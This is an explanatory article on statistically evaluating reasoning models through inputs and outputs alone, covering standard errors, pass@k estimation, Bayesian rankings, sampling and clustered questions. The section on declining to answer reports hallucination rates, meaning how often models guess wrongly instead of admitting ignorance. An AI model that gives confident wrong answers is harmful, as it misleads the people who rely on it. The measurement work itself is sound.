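# Statistical evaluation of reasoning models as black boxes: what it can and cannot establish

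## What a black-box test of a reasoning model measures

A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate a long chain of intermediate text before its final answer. In that text, the model can split a problem into parts, try an approach, check the result and start again, which tends to produce better answers in mathematics, coding and science. People test these models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, and report the share of questions the model answers correctly.

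Black-box evaluation means testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. The evaluator cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the internal activations it computes while running, or the data its developers trained it on. Most people outside the developer have only this kind of access. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are accessible only through restricted interfaces. Testing gives the evaluator a list of scores, and statistical analysis of these scores can support some claims about the model much better than others.

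### What comes back from the model

The evaluator sees the model's answer, but the developer withholds most of the reasoning text behind it. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, the company's models may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or fragments of words) on one problem. Customers pay for these tokens and can see how many there were, but they cannot read them and can only request a summary.

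Other developers have similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, explains that no setting returns the raw chain. A different model writes a summary, which the newer models leave out unless the customer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the summaries Gemini models return are also condensed versions of the "raw thoughts". A summary can help an evaluator guess where an answer went wrong, but it is weak evidence about what the chain contained because it is only an account of the chain, and in Anthropic's case a second model's account.

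Token probabilities are available even less often. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one, and some interfaces return those probabilities. Microsoft lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service, along with temperature, the setting that controls how random each draw is. An evaluator using that service therefore cannot see how close the model came to a different answer or reduce the randomness. The evaluator has to repeat the question to find out whether the model would answer the same way again.

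### Why the score is random

A score has two sources of randomness, and one is the variation in the model's answers. A reasoning model asked the same question twice will usually generate different tokens and a different chain of thought, and will sometimes reach a different answer. The variance of its score across repeated attempts at the same question is called the within-question variance.

The other comes from the choice of questions. Some are harder for a given model than others, so a test that happened to include a few more of the hard ones would have produced a lower score. The between-question variance is the variance of the model's expected score across questions. An evaluator can average out the randomness in the answers by asking each question many times, but this doesn't show how the model would have scored on other questions.

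*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of questions is the only source of randomness. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time the test is rerun. Suppose A would get half of all such questions right. The number it gets right in a random hundred then has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5, so a gap of two questions is not unusual. The identical reruns show that the models are consistent, but not which of them would do better on another hundred questions.

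Most benchmarks use their questions to represent a broader skill. For some tests, though, only the specific questions asked matter. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions the authorities have published, and attempts on particular open problems in mathematics. If a model settles one of those problems, its performance on other problems doesn't affect that result.

### The statistical vocabulary

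The *population* is the full set of questions the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. The *sample* is the set of questions the evaluator asks. A *run* is one independent attempt by the model at one question. An *estimate* is a number, here usually the average score, computed from the sample to approximate the unknown population value.

The *standard error* is the standard deviation that the estimate would show if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. Nobody does this, but the scores from a single evaluation contain enough information to approximate it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula. For n independent questions with scores s₁ to sₙ and average score s̄,

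SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ].

In words, the evaluator measures how widely the individual scores scatter around their average, divides that variance by the number of questions and takes the square root. When every score is either 1 or 0, a simpler version gives almost the same result:

SE = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ].

If a model gets 24 of 30 questions right, its average score is 0.8, and the simpler formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The version with n − 1 gives 7.4. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

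A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. The standard 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which for 24 out of 30 means from about 66% to 94%. The "95%" means that if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the *coverage*, which can be lower than 95%. The 1.96 comes from the Central Limit Theorem, according to which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, and 30 scores may be too few for that approximation to be accurate.

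A *p-value* measures how surprising a result would be under a specific assumption. Suppose a sceptic doubts that this model can get more than 60% of such questions right. If its true figure were exactly 60%, it would still answer at least 24 of 30 randomly chosen questions correctly about 1.7% of the time, so the p-value is about 1.7%. People often misread this as the probability that the sceptic is right, but calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely the sceptic was to be right before the test.

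*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance to report "better than 60%" only if the model gets at least 23 of the 30 right, a score that a model with a true accuracy of 60% would reach less than 5% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would reach it in about 76% of such tests, but one with a true accuracy of 70% would reach it in only 28%. A test of this size will therefore usually miss a real ten-point advantage, and failing to find a difference means little unless the evaluator also reports how large a difference the test could have found.

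### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The calculation for 24 out of 30 did not define what the 80% estimates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes two quantities that a test can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected score on the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score over all potential questions similar to them.

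Suppose the model with 24 right answers out of thirty always gives the same answer to the same question. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with a standard error of zero, because rerunning the benchmark would give the same score. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the same 80% has a standard error of about 7.3 points, because the model might have scored higher or lower on another thirty questions.

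Few reasoning models are so consistent. A model at the opposite extreme would have an 80% chance of answering each of the thirty questions correctly. It too might score 24 on a single run, but the standard error of 7.3 points would then come entirely from luck in the answers. That error would apply to benchmark accuracy as well, since a second run might yield 22 or 27. The marks from one run look identical for both models, and the usual formula measures only the total scatter. Repeated runs can show how much of it comes from the questions and how much from the answers.

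Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula gives valid intervals, although more runs per question, or a regression model that makes further assumptions, can narrow them. For benchmark accuracy, the same formula gives intervals that are much too wide, because it counts differences in difficulty between the questions as uncertainty about a score on those same questions. Some pairs of models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether one model beat the other and both be correct about the kind of accuracy they meant to measure.

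NIST lets evaluators choose the target and mainly asks them to state it. That seems right, but readers of a benchmark score nearly always want the generalized figure, because they are considering the model for some other use. If an evaluator reports the narrower interval without labeling it, they may misread it.

### Where the population comes from

Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions, and for most tests nobody has ever listed one. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets an analyst use the specific questions to estimate the underlying skill, and it justifies the formula for the standard error. Sometimes the population is real, as when an evaluator picks 500 questions at random from a bank of 20,000.

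People who build a test by hand think of questions, or collect them from exams and older benchmarks, and keep the ones they like. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 43.3% included hand-written questions. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. It is therefore wrong to treat the questions in most of these benchmarks as a random draw.

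A benchmark can systematically underrepresent some kinds of problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark built from AIME problems therefore contains few problems with awkward numbers, and a high score on it does not predict performance on them. The standard error does not reflect this limitation, because it measures only how much scores vary among the problems in the test.

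A larger test doesn't correct for biased question selection either, and it can make the evaluator more confident in a wrong score. Suppose a model would get 80% of a population of questions right, but the people compiling a test, perhaps to make it challenging, are twice as likely to pick a question the model gets wrong as one it gets right. Its expected score on the test is then about 67%. With 30 questions, the 95% interval around that score may well include 80%. With 30,000, it runs from about 66.1% to 67.2%, which excludes the true 80%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar simulation. Model responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest, but the researchers analyzed the samples as if they were random. The bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey panel.

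The standard error is still worth computing for a hand-written test. It estimates how far chance alone might have moved the score if the questions had been drawn at random. When two models differ by less than that, the difference is poor evidence of a general advantage, even under this most favorable assumption. When they differ by more, the evaluator still has to argue separately that the questions resemble the ones people care about.

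### The claims an evaluator may want to make

People use a score to support very different statements. The table lists the main ones, using the model with 24 right answers out of 30 as an example.

| Claim | What it needs beyond one marked test |
|---|---|
| It scores 80% on this test | An accurate answer key, and repeated runs if its answers vary |
| It would score about 80% on questions like these | Enough questions, and a reason to think they represent the rest |
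| It is better than another model | Scores for the other model, preferably on the same questions |
| It rarely fails | Far more questions or runs than an accuracy figure needs |
| It reasons soundly | Evidence about how it arrives at its answers |
| It behaves this way in use | Evidence that conditions of use resemble the test |

Even for the claims near the top, where the formulas apply most directly, researchers often don't use them. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

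Showing that a model rarely fails takes much more data than supporting an ordinary claim about its accuracy. A model that fails on one question in fifty will pass a random test of thirty questions without an error more than half the time. A perfect score on such a test therefore does not rule out a failure rate that would be intolerable in a system that checks drug doses, for example.

A correct answer may come from a valid argument, memory, a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out, and it gets the same mark in each case, so the mark does not establish that the reasoning was sound. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to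 which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. It is separate from precision because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can reproduce the same score repeatedly while systematically leaving out part of the ability in question. *EvalSafetyGap* proposes that evaluators state the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision the test should inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

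A test may also include none of the badly phrased requests, long documents and follow-up questions that a model meets in use. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a separate NIST draft on evaluation, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, scored on accuracy and twelve measures of reliability. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but insufficient. They call their findings preliminary, and the set of benchmarks was small, but the results are consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents that did well on benchmarks but less well in use.

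## Choosing the measure of success

An evaluator who asks every question several times has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 runs out of 10. A user who asks once has roughly a 30% chance of a right answer. A user who asks five times and can recognize a right answer has a much better chance, while one who needs five right answers in a row has almost none. The measure should match the way people will use the model. The evaluator should also pick it before seeing the scores, because the same runs can make a model look strong on one measure and weak on another.

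### Four ways to combine repeated runs

*Average single-run accuracy* is the share of correct runs on each question, averaged over the questions. It fits any use in which the model gets one attempt, which is most ordinary use. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis generally reports this measure as pass@1, averaged over one to five runs per question depending on the benchmark.

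*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. It fits tasks where something, such as a computer proof checker, can pick out a correct attempt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does). A programmer with such tests can generate many programs and keep one that passes. Pass@k also suits some safety tests, since an attacker can keep trying until a model complies with a harmful request.

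Pass@k gives too much credit when the user can't recognize the right answer. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@10 of 94%, although its user would be no better off with ten guesses than with one. The problem is much smaller on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and ten random guesses would include the right one only about 1% of the time.

The probability that all k runs are right, often written pass^k, suits a system that has to do the same job repeatedly without supervision. It falls quickly as k rises. A model with a 90% chance of success on every task gets five out of five runs right only 59% of the time. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks involving spreadsheets and documents.

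*Majority-vote accuracy* is the accuracy of the most common answer among k runs. On a two-option question, the majority of five runs is right 68% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, and 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model is usually right and hurts where it usually makes the same mistake. As k grows, the measure approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. It suits uses where someone can run the model several times but cannot check the answers. The answers must also be easy to match, as numbers are, because two essays will almost never be identical.

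Two models with the same single-run accuracy can differ greatly on the other measures. For example, Model A might get the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong on every run, while Model B has a 50% chance of getting each question right on each run, independently of its other runs.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average single-run accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
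| All ten runs right | 50% | 0.1% |
| Majority vote of ten runs | 50% | 50% to about 99% |

Model B fails a question ten times in a row with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. Its majority-vote accuracy depends on how often it repeats the same wrong answer. On two-option questions the vote is right half the time, but if B never gives the same wrong answer twice, the right answer nearly always wins. B is more useful to a programmer whose test suite can reliably identify a correct answer, while A is more useful to someone who needs to know in advance which jobs the model can do, once they have found out which half it gets right.

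### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to run the model k times on each question and record whether any run succeeded, but this gives a noisy estimate because each question yields only a single yes or no. The OpenAI researchers instead ran the model more than k times (200 runs per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all the runs.

Suppose that c of the n runs at a question are correct. Let C(n, k) be the number of different groups of k runs that someone could pick from the n. A group contains no correct run only if all its members come from the n − c wrong runs, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one correct run is therefore

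pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k wrong runs, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. To see why, let p be the model's chance of answering the question correctly on one run. Any particular group of k independent runs has probability (1 − p)ᵏ of containing no correct run. Since that holds for every group, the expected share of groups without a correct run is also (1 − p)ᵏ, even though the groups overlap.

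With n = 10 runs, c = 3 correct and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 21 of them contain only wrong runs. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The shortcut of using the observed 30% as the true probability p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.

The shortcut is too low on average, even though its result of 0.832 would be exactly right if p were known to be 0.3. The evaluator knows only that 3 runs out of 10 succeeded. If the model's true rate is 0.3, the count will vary between evaluations, and an unlucky count lowers the shortcut's result by more than a lucky one raises it. Over all possible counts, the shortcut averages 0.760, while the unbiased estimator averages the correct 0.832. The difference is small when n is much larger than k. With 50 correct runs out of 200, the unbiased estimator puts pass@10 at 94.8% and the shortcut puts it at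 94.4%.

When n is 200, the numbers of groups are huge, and computing them directly can cause numerical errors. Multiplying k fractions gives the same ratio without large numbers. In the example, the ratio is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a version that adds logarithms.

Similar reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that all k runs are right, C(c, k) / C(n, k). For 3 correct runs out of 10 and k = 2, that is 3/45, or 6.7%. In both cases the evaluator must apply the formula to each question and average the results. Putting a benchmark's overall accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give models A and B the same pass@10 of 99.9%, nearly twice the true figure for A.

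### A Bayesian alternative

Researchers also use pass@k to rank models on mathematics problems. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Don't Pass@k*, mainly because pass@k varies a lot between evaluations, especially when k is close to the number of runs, which makes the rankings unstable. They propose estimating each question's success probability by Bayesian inference. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution expressing what the evaluator believes before the test, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*.

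Their default prior is uniform, which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct runs out of n, the posterior mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2), as if the evaluator had seen one extra success and one extra failure. For 3 correct runs out of 10, this gives 33%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Averaging the posterior means over the questions gives an estimate for the whole benchmark, and an exact formula gives its standard deviation.

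The framework also handles partial credit. The evaluator sorts runs into categories, such as correct, partly correct and wrong, and gives each category a weight. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of the categories. Suppose five of a model's ten runs at a question are correct, three are partly correct and two are wrong, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The uniform prior adds one imaginary run to each category, so the estimate is (6 + 4 × 0.5)/13 = 62%, compared with a plain weighted average of 65%.

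Hariri and colleagues tried several such scoring schemes, some of which penalized confident errors or rewarded short answers. The same model came first under every scheme they selected, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. A black-box evaluator could not reproduce all of these schemes, because some rely on token probabilities.

With a uniform prior and the same number of runs for every model, this method ranks models exactly as the plain average does. When answers are scored right or wrong, a model with average accuracy a over N runs per question has a Bayesian estimate of (1 + Na)/(N + 2), which rises whenever a rises. The plain average therefore has any advantage in ranking that this method has over pass@k.

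The estimate can be misleading when there are few runs. For the earlier example of 24 right answers out of 30 on a single run, the formula gives 60% instead of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. This is because applying a uniform prior independently to each of the thirty questions amounts to a strong belief that the overall score is near 50%. With the same average, ten runs per question would give an estimate of 75%, and eighty would give 79%. Hariri and colleagues also derive a scaling factor that converts the posterior's standard deviation into one for the plain average. Reporting the plain average with that standard deviation seems safer.

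If an evaluator uses a different prior, such as one based on an older version of the same model, the ranking may differ from that of the plain average. In a simulation with eight artificial models, adding up to four earlier runs per question made the rankings more accurate when there were few new runs. Adding eight or sixteen made them less accurate once there were more new runs, because the old results outweighed the new.

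### How many runs gave a stable ranking

Hariri and colleagues first compared the measures on simulated models, for which they knew the correct ranking. They gave each of 11 models a fixed success probability on each of 30 questions, with model averages ranging from 23% to 73%, and simulated up to 80 runs per question. All the measures eventually produced the same ranking, but the plain average needed fewer runs to do so than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8.

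Separating models with similar averages took far more runs. Two of the artificial models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs per question, the evaluation ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 runs per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

The researchers then tested real models on problems from four mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University olympiad (BrUMO). They made 80 runs per question and used the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 as the reference. They then resampled these runs to measure how many it took for the ranking of 11 models to match the reference and stay there. With the plain average, it took about 27 runs on BrUMO and 44 on HMMT. With the pass@k measures, it took at least 48 on BrUMO and 69 on HMMT. On AIME 2025, the ranking sometimes failed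 to settle within 80 runs with every measure. With 20 models, this happened on all four contests.

A rough ranking needed far fewer runs. In all four contests, ten runs per question produced an order that agreed closely with the reference (a rank correlation above 0.9). An evaluator who only needs to separate strong models from weak ones can therefore stop long before the exact order stabilizes. Estimating an average precisely requires a separate calculation of the number of runs.

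These results are good evidence against using pass@k as a substitute for average accuracy, but weaker evidence against pass@k itself, because the reference ranking for the contests used average accuracy. Models A and B tie on average accuracy, and a ranking by pass@10 would rightly put B first. The posterior describes only the questions in the test, so its intervals are for accuracy on that benchmark. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fix biased datasets or badly designed scoring schemes.

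### When the model can decline to answer

All the measures so far treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, even though a user may find a confident error much worse than an admission of ignorance.

The usual remedy is to give one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is λ points and the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is one point, or more than 90% likely if the penalty is nine. The evaluator can set the penalty according to how much harm an error would do in the intended use.

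*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions built around such a penalty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which produces three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is one point. The hallucination rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

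In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, but a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rates among models tested earlier were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test has 3,000 questions, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

A ranking by accuracy can reverse when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Before the November releases, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining when it didn't have the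 answer. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

The hallucination rate is not enough by itself either. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. A model can also have a high rate but make few errors. If it answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest, its rate is 100%, though it is wrong only 5% of the time. Evaluators should report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate a score with whatever penalty for wrong answers they choose.

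The rate of guessing can also change a lot from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

### Cost and answer length

Reasoning models can often improve their answers by generating more text, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much text the model generated. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that both scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. Argon was still cheaper, at $1.99 per task against $3.26, but only because of Google's 50% launch discount. At the standard price it would cost $3.98. An evaluator should therefore report token counts as well as dollar costs, and state the date of the prices.

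Token use matters even more when the measure involves several runs, because a majority vote of ten uses about ten times as many tokens as a single answer. Two average runs of GPT-6 Astra together use 54,000 tokens, fewer than one run of Argon, so for a task with a reliable checker, comparing Astra's pass@2 with Argon's pass@1 would be fairer than giving each model one attempt.

Average cost divided by accuracy gives the cost per correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per run and is right half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 15 cents per run and is right 90% of the time costs about 17 cents. This figure is useful only if users can spot and discard wrong answers at little expense. Otherwise, it is better to keep cost and accuracy separate and look for the models that no other model beats on both, which form the Pareto frontier.

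The average length determines the bill, but it can hide a few extremely long runs, so evaluators should also report a high percentile, such as the length that 5% of runs exceed. Both figures should include failed runs, because a model may use most of its tokens on questions it never solves, and leaving those out would make it look cheaper than it is.

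## Sampling the questions

If an evaluator draws the questions at random, the standard error measures the uncertainty from that draw, and generalized accuracy refers to a real population of questions instead of an imaginary one. Few benchmark builders do this, but evaluators usually can when they write a new test or shorten a large one.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator starts by defining the population precisely enough to tell whether a given question belongs to it. "Legal questions" is too vague, but "questions about tenancy that users in England sent to this advice service in the first half of 2026" would do. The evaluator then needs a list of that population to draw from, called a *sampling frame*. Questions missing from the list cannot enter the test. For example, if the service deletes abandoned conversations, the score will not cover the questions in them.

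Records of real use often make the best list of questions to sample from. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) calls such a collection an operational dataset. The dataset can be very large because a human expert has to supply the right answers only for the sampled questions.

A random-number generator then picks the questions, and the evaluator records its seed so that others can repeat the draw. Replacing questions that look odd or are awkward to mark may make the test easier than real use, because those questions are part of the population. If a question has no right answer, the evaluator should drop it and report how many were dropped for this reason.

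### Strata and weights

A random sample can contain too few questions of some important kind. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the full list of questions into groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each. The groups might be topics or levels of difficulty, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing the new model's answers.

Suppose a pool contains 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and the evaluator draws 50 of each. The model gets 45 of the easy questions right (90%) and 20 of the hard ones (40%). The plain average of 65% is too low for the whole pool because hard questions make up half the sample but only a fifth of the pool. Each easy question in the sample represents 16 in the pool, and each hard one represents 4, so the model would get an estimated 45 × 16 + 20 × 4 = 800 of the 1,000 questions right, or 80%.

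In general, if stratum h makes up a share wₕ of the population, and the nₕ questions drawn from it have an average score s̄ₕ and a standard deviation of σₕ,

score = Σ wₕ s̄ₕ, SE = √[ Σ wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ ].

The table uses this formula to compare four ways of choosing 100 questions, assuming that the true accuracies are 90% and 40% and that the pool is much larger than the sample.

| Sample of 100 | Standard error, all questions | Standard error, hard questions |
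|---|---|---|
| Random, no strata | 4.0 points | about 11 points |
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 3.5 points | 11.0 points |
| 71 easy, 29 hard | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 3.7 points | 6.9 points |

The third row is the *Neyman allocation*, which gives the smallest overall error. It takes questions from each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. The differences in the middle column are small, so an evaluator who also wants to know how the model does on hard questions can draw 50 from each stratum with little loss of overall precision.

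Forgetting the weights can cause much larger errors. Asgari and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and used its confidence to steer the sampling toward likely mistakes. In samples of 200 from one set of 3,000 reviews, a simple random sample contained about 20 errors and a stratified sample about 79. The stratified sample is more useful to a developer looking for failures to fix. But its unweighted accuracy would be about 60%, when the true figure was 90%. Asgari and colleagues found that, even with weights, this kind of sample often estimated accuracy less well than a simple random sample did. An evaluator should therefore decide whether the purpose is to measure accuracy or to collect failures.

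### How many questions

For independent questions and one run each, the number needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus d is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the accuracy the evaluator expects. For a margin of 3 points at 80% accuracy, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 questions. An evaluator with no idea what accuracy to expect can use 50%, the worst case, which gives 1,068 for the 3-point margin. Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions somewhat, depending on how much the model's answers vary.

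An evaluator who only wants the model's score on a fixed pool needs fewer questions. If the pool has 1,000 questions and the model always gives the same answers, about 406 are enough for the 3-point margin, because the only uncertainty is about the remaining 594. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N the pool size. This *finite-population correction* doesn't apply to generalized accuracy, which concerns a population much larger than the pool.

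### Questions that share a source

Many tests contain several questions about the same passage, several variants of one template or several tasks from one code repository. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so five questions from one source usually carry less information than five from different sources.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the scores within a source are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sources. With m questions from each source, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent questions by a factor called the *design effect*:

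design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The shared source makes no difference if ρ is 0, while if ρ is 1, all m questions give the same result and count as one. With five questions per source and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the 3-point margin requires about 957 questions instead of 683.

Adding more questions from the same sources has limited benefit, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of sources divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 60 sources give no more precision than 600 independent questions, which is too few for the 3-point margin no matter how many questions the evaluator writes about each source.

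After the test, the evaluator can calculate a *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends whenever questions come in related groups. If sᵢ꜀ is the score on question i from source c, then

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄) ].

The added term takes every pair of questions from the same source and multiplies the distances of their scores from the overall average. The product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it, so sources on which the model does consistently well or badly increase the standard error. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and the model gets everything right on 16 passages and everything wrong on the other four. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the score of 80%, while the clustered formula gives 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent questions.

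Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two errors gives the number of independent questions each test is equivalent to.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Worth in independent questions |
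|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but gives nearly three times as much information by this measure. A report should therefore state the number of sources as well as the number of questions.

### Predicting the cost of using few sources

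An evaluator can compute the clustered standard error only after the test, and it needs a reasonable number of sources to work. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines whether an evaluator can predict the loss of precision beforehand from a small pilot or from other models' results.

The first experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu took 20 variants of each of 250 templates, which derive from 100 original questions, and had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every variant 64 times. Qiu then used the stored answers to simulate the same evaluation a thousand times and measure how much the score varied. Qiu changed only the number of templates, so every simulated test had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem.

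| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Using ten templates instead of a hundred more than tripled the spread. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide because its formula treats the 100 problems as independent. With ten templates, it therefore missed the true value about half the time. Resampling whole templates from the test data (a cluster bootstrap, which has the same purpose as clustered standard errors) produced intervals that missed much less often, but still too often, because ten templates give limited information about how much templates differ.

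To test the predictions, Qiu used 15 of the original questions as a pilot and measured the spread on the other 85. The pilot gave a correlation of about 0.74, so about three quarters of the variance came from differences between templates. The textbook design effect predicts that the ten-template test will have √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times the spread of the hundred-template test, but the measured ratio was 3.52.

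The textbook formula was too low because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The hundred-template test used a large share of those available, including 30 of the 40 at the hardest level, which made its score unusually stable. Qiu's fuller calculation includes finite-population corrections. For a single stratum with equally large sources, it is

variance = (1 − t/T) σ_b²/t + (1 − m/M) σ_w²/(tm) + σ_a²/(tm),

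where the evaluator draws t of T sources and m of the M questions in each. The three variances are those between sources (σ_b²), between questions within a source (σ_w²) and between attempts at the same question (σ_a²). With these corrections the predicted ratio was 3.49, almost exactly right. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot questions, and individual predictions were off by between −13% and +16%.

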